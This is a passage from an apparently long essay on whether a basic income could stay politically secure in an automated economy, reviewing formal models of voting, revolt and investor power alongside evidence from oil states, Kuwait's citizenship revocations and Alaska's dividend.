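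Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, expected workers to resist as well. He thought most of them would consider it unfair for healthy people to live on other people's labour, and he agreed with them. In an automated economy, fewer people would have reason to resent this, but they would be the remaining producers, whose resentment matters most in the scarce-worker version of the argument.

Gough describes how Van Parijs answered the fairness complaint in his 1995 book. Van Parijs argued that good jobs are scarce, so anyone who holds one has more than an equal share of a valuable asset and owes something to those who have none. A tax on earnings collects what they owe. This argument might persuade a philosopher, but it would stop a few indispensable engineers from striking against the tax only if the engineers themselves accepted it.

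*The feasibility of universal grants under democratic capitalism* (1986), by the political scientist Przeworski, addressed a question he returned to two years later with a formal model of investors and the state. Van der Veen and Van Parijs closed the symposium with *Universal grants versus socialism* (1986), a defence of their original article. Its title framed the dispute as a comparison of two systems, which Van Parijs was still making a decade later.

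According to Gough, Van Parijs had two answers by 1995 to the objection that owners could withhold investment or move their capital abroad. He doubted that owners would stay hostile once they saw the economic benefits of a basic income, such as a more flexible labour market. He also argued that international competition would constrain any feasible form of socialism, unless countries reversed globalisation. His long-term solution was a global basic income, supported by democratic institutions above the national level.

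The first of those answers depends on owners needing workers. A flexible labour market is worth paying for if a company hires a lot of people, but a company that runs on machines gains almost nothing from it. The second answer is a fair reply to Wright, as a socialist, but showing that a rival system has the same problem does not solve it for a single country with a basic income to fund.

Wright returned to the subject when the journal *Basic Income Studies* reprinted the 1986 article in 2006. *Basic Income as a Socialist Project* assumes that a generous grant would not damage the incentives of workers or investors. Wright thought such a grant would shift the balance of power toward workers, because fewer people would compete for each job and workers on strike could live on the grant, which he described as an "unconditional and inexhaustible strike fund".

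The British miners' strike suggests a limit to using a basic income as a strike fund, since the government that paid benefits to strikers' families also cut those benefits. A universal grant would be harder to cut for strikers alone, because a government would have to add a condition to an unconditional payment. Even so, a strike fund only helps people whose absence from work would hurt someone.

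### Taxing only what owners consume

Two years after the symposium, Przeworski and the political scientist Michael Wallerstein tested the theory of investor power with a formal model. They noted that Marxist and neoclassical writers agreed that any government under capitalism must protect the basic interests of the people who own productive wealth, whoever wins the election. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) concluded that this is false once the right taxes and transfers are in place, because almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is then compatible with continued private investment. But they found that it may be true while owners are waiting for those taxes to take effect.

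The tax that achieves this applies to the profits that owners consume but not to those they reinvest. For example, suppose an owner has 100 of profit and a project that returns 10% in a year.

With a 50% tax on consumed profits, an owner with 100 in profit can spend it now and consume 50 after tax, or invest the full 100, have 110 next year and consume 55 after tax. Waiting a year still earns 10%, as it would with no tax. The tax halves the owner's consumption whichever year they choose, so it does not affect the choice.

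An ordinary 50% tax on all profits, by contrast, takes 50 at once and leaves the owner only 50 to invest. That earns 5, of which the tax takes 2.50, so the owner ends up with 52.50. The reward for waiting has fallen from 10% to 5%, and some projects that were worth doing no longer are.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers a recent parallel. It models firms that replace workers and so destroy some of the spending that all firms rely on. In this model, a proportional tax on profits does not change how much each firm automates, because the plan that maximises a firm's profit also maximises any fixed share of it. This is a drawback in the paper, where the aim is to slow automation, but an advantage for funding a basic income.

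Neither result applies to an owner who can move to another country. A firm that could make 100 before tax in a country with a 50% tax, or 70 in a country with a 20% tax, would keep 50 in the first and 56 in the second, so it would move even though the first country's tax had not distorted any decision it made there. Przeworski and Wallerstein's result is therefore a stronger reply to the common version of the theory, that taxes discourage investment, than to Wright's point about capital flight.

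Concentrated ownership weakens Wright's point about political disinvestment. When a project pays as well after the tax as before, an owner who refuses to invest for political reasons gives up that profit, and a rival can take the opportunity. Thousands of owners would find it hard to keep up such a boycott. Half a dozen companies that owned most of the machines could manage it more easily, so the protection against a boycott is weakest in the highly concentrated economy that the owner version describes.

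In the same example, the timing of the tax causes a problem. If there is no tax this year and owners expect a 50% tax on consumed profits next year, an owner who can earn a 10% return has a choice between consuming 100 now and 55 next year, so it makes sense to spend the money now. Even an expected rise from zero to about 9% would cancel the reward for investing. A government that campaigned on such a tax, won and took a year to pass it would see investment fall in the meantime, and might be blamed for the slump before the first payment went out. Once the tax is in force and owners believe the rate will stay the same, they no longer have this reason to hold back.

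This is a problem for the 1986 proposal because its grant is supposed to keep rising, and if the tax rate rises too, owners will always expect another increase. Suppose the tax on consumed profits rises by one percentage point a year. At a 50% tax rate, an owner with 100 in profit can consume 50 now or invest and consume 53.90 next year, a return of 7.8% instead of the 10% available under a constant tax rate. At 80%, the return is 4.5%. At 90%, the owner can consume 10 now or 9.90 next year, so investing loses money. The early tax increases would do little damage, but the later ones would stop private investment unless productivity growth could raise the grant without further tax increases.

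A tax on consumption also leaves the ownership of machines untouched. An owner who lives modestly and reinvests everything else pays almost nothing, and their share of the country's capital keeps growing. The tax could fund a generous grant from owners who spend heavily without giving recipients any more influence over owners who invest. Because it spares investment, it also favours the people who control investment, which is a drawback if the aim is to shift power over production.

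Governments seem to respond to investors, though less than the strongest version of the theory predicts. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, used data for 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Low business investment went together with later cuts in the tax burden on companies, and the cuts were larger during economic crises. During crises, low investment also led to cuts in personal income tax. But the effects were small. Strong unions and a large industrial workforce pushed governments the other way in that period, so the results are a poor guide to what investors could get from a government that didn't face such pressure.

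### The 2024 update

Almost forty years later, Van der Veen returned to the idea of a capitalist road to communism with the economist Loek Groot. They argued that it deserved another look because new technology had made a society with little paid labour a realistic prospect, and because welfare states had become more unequal and less favourable to basic income. *Revisiting the capitalist road to communism* (Van der Veen and Groot, 2024) presents a simple economic model in which the basic income rises as technology saves labour. A journal version, *Unconditional basic income and the post-labor world*, followed in 2025.

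Their model separates capital that complements labour, such as a crane that needs a driver, from capital that fully replaces it. If a robot can do the driver's whole job for 10 an hour, the wage for that job cannot stay above 10 for long, and it falls further when the robot gets cheaper. The model can therefore describe an economy in which investment first raises wages and later produces machines that workers have to compete with.

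In the baseline simulation, the transition is economically feasible, so a rising basic income can be funded throughout, but political viability is harder to achieve. Van der Veen and Groot tried two versions of a scenario that adds market socialist reforms, which generally means some form of social ownership of capital while firms still compete in markets. These reforms made the transition politically viable to some extent, depending on how society distributes power over technology.

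That condition changes the original claim considerably. In 1986 the capitalist road was attractive because it avoided any change of ownership. The 2024 version needs the kind of reforms that road was meant to avoid, which brings it closer to the mixed road that Wright had called feasible but precarious. Wright and van der Veen started from opposite sides of the argument, but both concluded that a basic income is affordable in theory and insecure without some public say over capital.

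In the simulations, the transition looks most promising when labour and automation capital become more productive at similar rates. One likely reason is that wages then keep up, so many people still earn, pay taxes and can withhold their labour while the grant grows. If robots improved much faster than workers, the economy might be richer, but the transition would depend on the goodwill of the robots' owners much sooner. Van der Veen and Groot also found that a society can reach their version of communism without reaching the final stage, where no labour is needed. A basic income could therefore do most of what they wanted from it while people still had some bargaining power.

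That requires someone to be able to steer technology, since a private company will normally build whichever machine is more profitable. *Beyond Redistribution*, written for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars who study law and political economy, similarly criticises the basic income plans popular with technology executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman for leaving out the question of who controls the technology. One possible response is universal basic capital, which would give each citizen a right to part of the income from capital. Payments would then rise automatically with the capital stock, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out. But a right to income is weaker than a vote on what the company builds, and van der Veen and Groot's condition concerns the vote.

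## 1981 to 2015: votes, revolt and economic power in formal models

The most obvious objection to the pessimistic argument is that if automation left most adults living on transfers, those adults would also be most of the voters. Even with no work to withhold, they could elect a government that taxed the producers and kept the payments coming. Economists put this idea into a formal model in 1981. Over the next three decades, others modelled how a rich minority might resist a majority, and looked for evidence that it does.

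### The voter in the middle

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) models a government that taxes all earnings at the same rate and shares out the revenue equally. People who earn less than the average get back more than they pay, and the less people earn, the higher the tax rate they want. The voter with the median income therefore decides the rate, because everyone poorer will join her in rejecting a lower rate than she wants and everyone richer will join her in rejecting a higher one. A few very high incomes usually pull the average above the median, so she wants some redistribution.

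She doesn't want to take everything, because people work less when taxes rise. Suppose output responds to taxes as it did in the formula for the revenue peak, with *e* measuring the strength of the response, and let *m* be average income divided by the median voter's income. Her preferred tax rate is then

*t* = (*m* − 1) / (*m* − 1 + *m* × *e*)

Meltzer and Richard's own formula also accounts for people working less because the transfer has grown. The results below omit that effect and assume that *e* is 0.25 and that the economy would produce 1,000 without taxes.

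| Average income compared with the median voter's | Tax rate she prefers | Output | Paid out in transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.25 times as high | 44% | 863 | 384 |
| Twice as high | 67% | 760 | 507 |
| Five times as high | 76% | 699 | 532 |
| She earns nothing | 80% | 669 | 535 |

A median voter with no earnings picks the tax rate that raises the most money. In this model, automation increases transfers, contrary to what the pessimists predict, because the median voter becomes poorer as people lose their earnings. Meltzer and Richard thought something like this had already happened, first when poorer people got the vote and later when the number of pensioners rose.

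Meltzer and Richard's model has no capital, though. Its rich people are very productive workers, so it fits the scarce-worker version better than the owner version. Meltzer and Richard pointed out that a pensioner with a lot of property has reason to vote for taxes on wages and against taxes on property. If a country spread shares widely but unevenly, some of its basic income recipients could vote with the owners.

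The model has not done well in tests. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* compared American states between 1979 and 1991 and found little sign that states redistributed more as their incomes became more unequal. One difficulty is that greater inequality does not always mean a larger gap between average and median income. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013) give the example of two societies, each with three groups of equal size. The groups earn 2, 3 and 7 in the first society and 0, 4 and 8 in the second, which is more unequal. The average is 4 in both. The median voter in the first earns 3 and wants a tax, while the median voter in the second earns 4 and wants none.

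That difficulty would disappear in a country where more than half the voters earned nothing, since the median voter would be far below the average by any measure. But the poor results may also mean that governments don't do what the median voter wants, in which case a majority of recipients would have less protection than the table implies.

### When revolt pays

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson ask why the rich ever extended the vote in countries where most people had none. They use the distinction between formal and actual power, which they call de jure and de facto power. If two people want the same piece of fruit and there is no law, the stronger one has de facto power and gets the fruit. A group without a vote can still have de facto power if it can riot, strike or overthrow the government.

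In their simplest model, a rich elite receives a share θ of all income and everyone else shares the remaining 1 − θ. The elite sets the tax rate. The citizens then decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys a fraction µ of the economy's output, and the citizens divide the 1 − µ that is left. So they gain from revolting if 1 − µ is greater than 1 − θ, which is the same as

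θ > µ

In words, revolt pays when the rich take a larger share of income than a revolt would destroy.

Suppose the rich receive 0.7 of total income and a revolt would destroy 0.4 of the total. The citizens have 0.3 now and could have 0.6 after a revolt. If taxing costs nothing, the rich must transfer at least 0.3 to them to prevent a revolt. If the rich are a tenth of the population and the government shares the revenue equally among everyone, this takes a tax rate of 50%, at which the rich pay 0.35 and get 0.05 back. If a revolt would destroy 0.8, the citizens would end up with only 0.2, less than they have now, and the rich would not need to transfer anything.

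The case with 0.4 destroyed resembles the last row of the bargaining example, in which the state could seize the machines and make 600 out of a possible 1,000. Recipients got 800 in that example because the two sides split the gain from avoiding a fight, but they get only 600 here because the elite makes the offer and has no reason to offer more than the minimum. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism persists, uses the same result. In its model, the rich redistribute exactly enough to prevent a revolt, so revolts never happen, but the threat of one still determines the size of the transfer.

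Automation changes both sides of the condition. If machines take over paid work, θ rises, and the citizens have less to lose from revolt. With µ at 0.4, raising the rich's share from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the necessary transfer from 0.3 to 0.5. The citizens' total income stays at 0.6, because their earnings fall from 0.3 to 0.1. As long as they would otherwise gain from revolt, their total income is 1 − µ, and a growing part of it comes as a transfer.

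The citizens' standard of living therefore depends mainly on µ, and automated policing would probably raise µ. Acemoglu and Robinson use µ loosely to cover both how hard it is to organise a revolt and how much damage one would do. Automated surveillance would make organising harder, and drones could make the fighting more destructive. If µ rose to 0.8 and the rich's share rose to 0.9, the necessary transfer would be 0.1, and the citizens would live on 0.2 of output instead of 0.6.

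The two versions of the argument also imply different values of µ. In the scarce-worker version, the threat of revolt would be weak, because rebels can't take over what an engineer knows, and a revolt that drove the last few experts abroad could destroy nearly everything. In the owner version, rebels can take over a data centre and, if it mostly runs itself, keep most of what it produces, so the threat could be much stronger unless the owners could disable the machines from a distance.

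The elite can also choose repression, and has more reason to when its share of income is larger. Conceding 0.3 out of 0.7 costs the rich 43% of their income, so they would rather repress if that cost them less. With a share of 0.9 and µ still at 0.4, the concession costs them 56%, so they would accept more expensive repression to avoid it. Acemoglu (2026) concludes in his lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, that democracy tends to arise at middling levels of inequality. In very equal countries the citizens have little reason to revolt, and in very unequal ones the rich have too much to lose from elections. An economy run by a few owners of machines would be very unequal, and repression would also be cheaper there.

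*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of writing about AI risk, objects to a scenario that simply assumes an AI-enhanced security force would prevent a revolution. It imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc between the two sides, made up of employees, service firms and others who depend on the AI industry for their living and might defend it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has no such group. If it existed, the owners would have human supporters, whom they could also lose.

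Recipients would have to organise, too. A successful revolt benefits all the poor, including those who stayed at home, so each person is tempted to leave the danger to others. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the Viet Minh, the communist movement in Vietnam, dealt with this by giving land only to peasants who cooperated. People defending a basic income could hardly do the same, because the payment goes to everyone by definition.

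### Promises and the vote

Citizens can't keep up a threat for long, because crowds go home and the wars and slumps that weaken a government end. Acemoglu and Robinson's main argument is that this makes the elite's promises hard to believe. The rich may offer generous transfers during protests, but they will still be in charge next year, when the threat has passed and they have no reason to pay.

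The tax needed to prevent a revolt depends on how often the citizens could revolt. In the same example, the elite is a tenth of the population and receives 0.7 of all income, and a revolt would destroy 0.4 of all income. Suppose also that people value a payment a year from now at 90% of one today. If the citizens could revolt every year, a 50% tax every year would satisfy them. If they could revolt in only half of all years, chosen at random, the elite would pay only in those years, and the tax would have to be 91%. If they could revolt in one year out of ten, even a 100% tax in those years would not be enough, so they would do better to revolt at the first chance, although both sides would prefer a peaceful deal.

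A contract can't solve the problem, because the courts that would enforce it belong to the state making the promise. The citizens can threaten to punish a broken promise at their next opportunity, and Acemoglu shows in his lectures that this lets the elite credibly promise more, up to a limit. But the threat has little effect if the next opportunity is far away.

Acemoglu and Robinson compare the remaining solution, giving citizens the vote, to a postdated cheque. A trader who doubts that a customer will pay next month can take a cheque now and cash it then, so the customer no longer decides whether to pay. The vote similarly lets the people who receive transfers decide whether to continue them. J. R. Stephens, who spoke for the Chartists in their campaign for the vote in Britain, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question" in 1839. A riot might have won his listeners food once,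 but they would have needed the vote to secure it every year.

The problem applies closely to basic income. Workers can still strike, and governments still depend on the taxes they pay. Suppose workers accept rapid automation in return for a promised basic income. Most payments would fall due after they had lost the leverage that won the promise. They might never have another chance to punish a government that broke it. In that case, only votes, or some claim on the machines that owners couldn't cancel, would enforce the deal.

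A majority of voters also struggles to make credible promises. Recipients might offer owners a 60% tax instead of 80% in exchange for political peace, and would lose little revenue. But owners would know the same majority could raise the rate after the next election, so they might prefer to move their capital or support a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson explain coups against democracies by this lack of trust. In its account of the work that won them a Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) used the same reasoning to explain why rulers keep institutions that make their countries poorer.

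Some concessions have lasted without a transfer of power. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over. *Crisis without Collapse* treats this case as the prototype. The insurance outlived both the ban and Bismarck, but it went to workers whom German industry and the German army badly needed, so it isn't clear that a payment to people without work would have been as safe. *Crisis without Collapse* mentions two ways besides the vote to make a concession last: social rights written into a constitution, and automatic stabilisers, such as benefits that rise in a recession without new legislation. Both make a promise harder to break, but a powerful enough group could repeal them.

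### Owners who buy influence, and owners who can leave

In a democracy, recipients would already have the vote, so the danger would be that their votes stopped mattering. Acemoglu and Robinson modelled this in 2008 with a society of large landowners and many citizens. The landowners gain if they can keep wages down by force. Each of them can spend money on actual power, such as lobbying, control of local police or private militias. The citizens spend nothing, because there are so many of them that a single contribution would make almost no difference.

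Suppose there are ten landowners, and democracy gives the citizens an advantage that would cost 30 units to offset. In the model's main result, each landowner spends 3 units more than under a dictatorship, and the elite is exactly as likely to get its way. Each landowner keeps spending until another unit would no longer add enough influence to be worth it, and he reaches that point at the same balance of power under either system.

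This result directly challenges the median voter model, and it is more worrying for recipients when there are fewer owners. The elite's chance of control rises with the amount each member stands to gain and falls as the number of members grows, because each then gets a smaller part of the benefit. Half a dozen companies facing an 80% tax would have a lot at stake and few partners to share the cost of fighting it. Acemoglu's historical example is the American South, where black people were free and had the vote after the Civil War, but planters found other ways to keep a poorly educated, low-paid workforce.

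The result depends on money being equally useful to the elite under both systems. A democracy that can limit what money buys, through spending rules or an independent police force, reduces the elite's chance of control. If the vote gives citizens a large enough advantage, the landowners may stop trying to gain control, and democracy can then be permanent. Under this model, recipients therefore have reason to care about campaign finance and policing as much as about the size of the payment.

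Owners also resist less when they can move their wealth, as Boix argued in his 2003 book *Democracy and Redistribution*. By the earlier revenue formula, a majority with no earnings would choose a tax of 80% if *e* were 0.25, but only 33% if owners could leave easily and *e* were 2. Owners facing the 80% tax have far more reason to overturn an election. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly conclude that democracy is less likely to survive where the elite's wealth is mostly land, which is easy to tax.

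This means that the conditions for a large basic income conflict with the conditions for a secure democracy. Coordinating taxes across countries would make mobile capital easier to tax, but by the same logic it would give the owners of that capital more reason to care who wins elections.

*Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, a review by the American sociologist Kenworthy (2026), finds that capital flight from rich democracies has been fairly minor, because firms make money from the skilled employees, business networks and good infrastructure there. Kenworthy accepts that investors have sometimes forced governments to retreat, as they did in France in the early 1980s, when President François Mitterrand gave up much of his spending and nationalisation programme. Automation would make skilled employees less of a reason to stay in rich countries, though a company running data centres would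 still need reliable electricity and courts.

### Did the threat of revolt win the vote?

It is hard to measure how likely a revolution seemed to a nineteenth-century government, so *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) uses revolutions in other countries as a proxy, assuming that news of an uprising abroad frightened rulers and encouraged rebels at home. The paper records 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, bases its main measures on the 16 largest, and gives more weight to closer events in most of its tests.

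They then compared these events with the share of men who could vote in 12 western European countries. One extra revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in that share. Because extensions of the vote tended to last, one extra event every year would have raised the share by about 30 points in the long run. They also studied the timing of reforms in a wider sample of 21 countries and found that an extra event raised the odds of a reform by 75%.

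Something else, such as liberal ideas or bad harvests, could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms across Europe. Aidt and Jensen allowed for national income, schooling, cities, war and the number of liberal writers from each country, and the link between revolution and reform remained. They calculated that unmeasured factors would need to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. The order of events also fits the view that revolutions prompted reform. King Frederick VII of Denmark offered a wider franchise in March 1848, as revolution was moving across central Europe. Lord Grey, who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

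This is good evidence that people with actual power can use it to gain formal power, and it counts against the view that fear of revolt had little to do with the spread of democracy. It is weaker evidence about basic income. The European workers who frightened their rulers also staffed the factories and armies, so a revolt by them would have done damage that a revolt by people without jobs might not. Aidt and Jensen found some sign that war led to wider suffrage, which suggests that the need for soldiers mattered too.

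### What the vote has been worth since

If the median voter model is right, countries that become democratic should tax more and become more equal. Acemoglu, Naidu and their co-authors tested this in a 2015 handbook on income distribution, using data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010. They classified each country as democratic or not in each year and compared the countries that changed with those that didn't. They found that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16% in the long run, which would take a country from 20% of GDP to a little over 23%. But they found no consistent effect on inequality.

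They offer several explanations. Democracy can open good jobs and businesses to people whom a dictatorship had kept out, which makes the newly free group more unequal, as may have happened in South Africa after apartheid. Middle-income voters may also vote the money to themselves, which economists call Director's Law. That would be less of a problem for a basic income, because in a country where most people lived on transfers, the voters in the middle would be recipients. The explanation closest to the pessimists' fear is capture, where a rich elite keeps control in spite of elections. Inequality tended to rise after democracy arrived in countries where a few people owned most of the land, as the 2008 model predicts. However, the inequality data are poor, and the study was designed to look for stable patterns, not to prove causes.

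The best-known American evidence comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens. According to Kenworthy, Gilens used opinion surveys from 1981 to 2002 to compare what people with high, middle and low incomes wanted, then checked whether government policy changed within four years. Across 1,779 policy outcomes, when the groups disagreed, the government was more likely to do what high-income people wanted. In a 2014 article using the same cases, Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy.

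Critics have pointed out that high-income and middle-income Americans wanted different things on only 10% of the policies, so ordinary people usually got what they wanted when the well-off wanted it too. That would help them little in a dispute over taxes for a basic income, where the two groups would probably disagree. The surveys also include too few people from the top 1% to study, so "high income" means roughly the 90th percentile. Someone at that level is likely to be a manager or a doctor, who might lose a job to automation and need the basic income too. The data can't show how much influence the owners of large companies had.

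There is also little sign so far that influence becomes more unequal as wealth does. Gilens found a small gap in influence in the 1960s, a larger one under Presidents Reagan and Clinton, and a smaller one again under George W. Bush, while income inequality kept rising. Kenworthy also cites two comparisons of rich democracies in which governments favoured the better-off by about the same amount whether incomes were fairly equal or very unequal. In all these countries, most households still lived on wages or pensions linked to past work, and their employers and governments still needed them.

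## 2001 to 2026: do people who produce little keep their transfers?

Those comparisons come from countries that still need most of their people to work, so they can't show how people fare when the economy has little use for them. Some groups are already close to that position. Citizens of Gulf states live largely on oil money that few of them help to earn, Alaskans receive a yearly payment from an oil-funded investment fund, and rich countries support millions of pensioners, children and disabled people. Their experience is the closest available test of the fourth premise, that policy follows leverage.

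### Oil and political voice

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy defined a "rentier state" in its modern sense as a state that receives large rents from abroad. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield. Hazem Beblawi, who edited a 1987 book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani, narrowed the definition. According to *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), he required that foreigners pay the rent, that it go straight to the state, and that only a few people generate it while the majority distribute or spend it. The last condition could also describe a highly automated economy, which is why some writers on AI later warned of an "intelligence curse".

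Mahdavy and Beblawi argued that a government with this kind of income doesn't need to tax its citizens and so has less reason to answer to them. Their claim is about political voice. Whether citizens keep their transfers is a separate question, because a state can provide one without the other. Most of the statistical research covers only voice.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published an influential study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil and mineral exports scored lower on the Polity index, a standard rating of how democratic a government is, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He found tentative support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduced the pressure for democracy, oil money paid for stronger security forces, and oil wealth did little to move people into the kinds of jobs and education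 that help them organise.

Ross later described a weakness in his own measure of oil dependence. The United States produces more oil per person than Nigeria but uses it at home, so Nigeria looks far more dependent on exports. Poor and badly governed countries can therefore score high on dependence because they are poor.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a deeper objection in 2011. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, because it might have been a monarchy without oil. They collected data that ran from 1800 to 2006 for some countries, and followed each country as its reliance on oil and minerals changed. Over the long run, they found no sign that more reliance made a country less democratic, and some of their estimates linked it to more democracy.

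Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 by reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data, letting the effect of oil differ before and after the 1970s. They found that oil did little harm to democracy in the earlier period but made a move to democracy less likely in the later one. They attributed the change to governments receiving more of the money. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries, and then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated its terms.

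Both results can be right, because a long-run average mixes decades when companies held the rents with decades when governments did. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger to citizens' political voice comes from money the government receives without taxing them. That would be a problem for Meade's plan to pay a social dividend from public property, and for sovereign wealth funds generally, because a government that owned the machines would need its citizens' taxes even less than one that taxed private owners.

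The evidence that oil hinders democracy is strongest for countries that were already dictatorships. Of the 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or in their first year of independence after that, none with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic by 2006. A review that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Oil's effect on existing democracies is much less clear. Some studies in Ross's review find that it makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps to bring down poorer ones. Rich democracies with a lot of oil are rare, so researchers have few cases to compare.

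A country that already holds free elections when automation arrives would fall into this unsettled category. Studies within democracies give a hint of what could happen there. In the United States, Brazil and Argentina, local politicians tended to stay in office longer when their governments received windfalls. In Brazil, extra federal money was also associated with less educated candidates for mayor and more corruption found in audits. Elections continued in all three countries but put less pressure on incumbents.

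### Transfers in the Gulf

Gulf governments have paid generous transfers for decades to citizens who had little or no say in how they were governed. In Kuwait, whose system is typical, citizenship gives access to healthcare, education, public-sector jobs, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National's *Kuwait's mass citizenship revocations explained* (2025). This counts against a simple version of the pessimists' argument, in which people who produce little soon lose their support.

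Citizens are only about 1.5 million of Kuwait's 4.5 million residents, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. These workers are essential as a group, but each has very little leverage because employers can recruit replacements abroad and the state can deport them. In 2025, Kuwait began requiring foreign workers in private companies to get their employer's permission before leaving the country, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025*.

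The rulers had other reasons to pay their citizens. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free staple foods, and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this kind of spending from a government that fears a revolt. Citizens also staff the ministries, the police and much of the army, so they could withhold more labour than their small part in oil production suggests.

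Payments have gone down as well as up. Saudi Arabia cut allowances for public employees in 2016, when oil was cheap, and restored them the following April. In 2020 it ended a cost-of-living allowance and tripled its value-added tax to 15%, and those changes lasted. Citizens had no vote on any of these decisions.

Oil monarchies also differ from the situation described in the owner version of the argument. Gulf rulers control the oil themselves, and an oilfield can't move abroad, so they don't face a separate class of owners who might leave if transfers cost too much.

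### Kuwait changes who counts as a citizen

A government can also cut its transfers by reducing the number of people who qualify. Kuwait has been doing this since March 2024 by revoking people's nationality, though cutting transfers may not be its main motive. A committee under the interior minister reviews nationality files, using evidence that includes DNA tests and iris scans, and the cabinet approves the revocations. Revocations passed 35,000 by the end of 2024 and reached about 50,000 by August 2025.

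The government then stopped publishing regular totals. An independent tracker that follows the decrees in the official gazette had counted 71,059 cases by mid-April 2026, or 4.6% of Kuwait's citizens, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. Wives, children and grandchildren who obtained their nationality through someone named in a decree can lose it too. A Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000, though nobody outside the government can check this. Revocations continued in December 2026, when Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported a new decree.

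Officials say they are removing forgers and people who illegally hold two nationalities. Some cases fit that description. IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships* mentions a man who used a fictitious birth certificate and then registered 74 fake children and grandchildren. But New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had obtained their nationality legally. The largest group, nearly 29,000 by official figures, is foreign-born women who had married Kuwaiti men. Many had given up their first nationality because Kuwait forbids holding two, so the revocation left them stateless.

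Accounts differ on what these people lost. The government temporarily let women naturalised through marriage keep using some services while they appealed. IMI Daily reports that women keep their jobs and salaries and that retirees keep their pensions. However, *Kuwait stop destroying Kuwaiti families and society with mass arbitrary citizenship revocations*, a briefing by the rights group Salam DHR, lists pension income among the losses, along with healthcare, education, employment, businesses and property. New Lines Magazine met a mother who had depended on a state allowance for widows and housewives and now expected to be unable to pay her rent. DAWN's *A Crisis of Statelessness* reports that the government deported one woman to Egypt, away from her daughters, and froze her bank accounts.

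The official protections probably helped many people, but the government could withdraw them. The interior minister said that women would get their privileges back only if their "security file is clean". A statelessness expert quoted in Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile* said that the cabinet chose the members of the committee that hears appeals, and that no court can review a revocation.

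Money was one motive among several. Andrew McIntosh of Salam DHR told Middle East Eye that revoking citizenship was partly a way to maintain welfare and the public sector for the remaining citizens without ruining the economy. Others see a campaign against critics, and a December 2024 law allows the state to revoke citizenship for criticising the emir. New Lines Magazine emphasises nativism, the belief that only families settled in Kuwait before 1920 are real Kuwaitis. Wealth did not guarantee protection. In October 2026 Gulf media named the billionaire investor Mahmoud Haidar among at least 415 people who lost their citizenship, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). Kuwait was trying to attract wealthy foreigners at the same time.

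Political voice and transfers turned out to be linked in Kuwait. After Iraq's invasion in 1990, the country extended political rights to the children of naturalised citizens and later to women, and Bedouin representatives became the core of the parliamentary opposition. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, and revocations of citizenship rose steeply from that October. Parliament had not reliably protected people from revocation, since a nativist campaign had earlier defeated a proposal to let courts decide such cases. The emir also wanted both changes, so the dissolution may have made the revocations easier without causing them. Still, revocations had not reached this scale while parliament was sitting.

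BIEN's definition of a basic income would not have protected these people. It requires the payment to reach everyone, but someone has to decide who is a member of the society. If a government can take away membership without a court's approval, it can remove whole groups of recipients and still meet the definition.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska combines an unconditional payment with free elections. In 1976 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to pay residents part of the earnings each year to give them a personal reason to stop politicians from wasting the money.

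Alaska's first dividend plan gave more to people who had lived there longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982, and the state instead sent each eligible resident the same amount, $1,000. For more than three decades, a formula based on the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings set the dividend. When lawmakers asked in a 1999 advisory vote whether they could use some of those earnings for public services, about 83% of voters said no.

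In 2016, after a fall in oil prices left Alaska with a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued together with two former senators, arguing that the law already committed the money to residents without a yearly vote. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. It held that the 1976 amendment did not exempt the dividend from the ordinary budget process, in which the legislature must approve spending and the governor may veto it.

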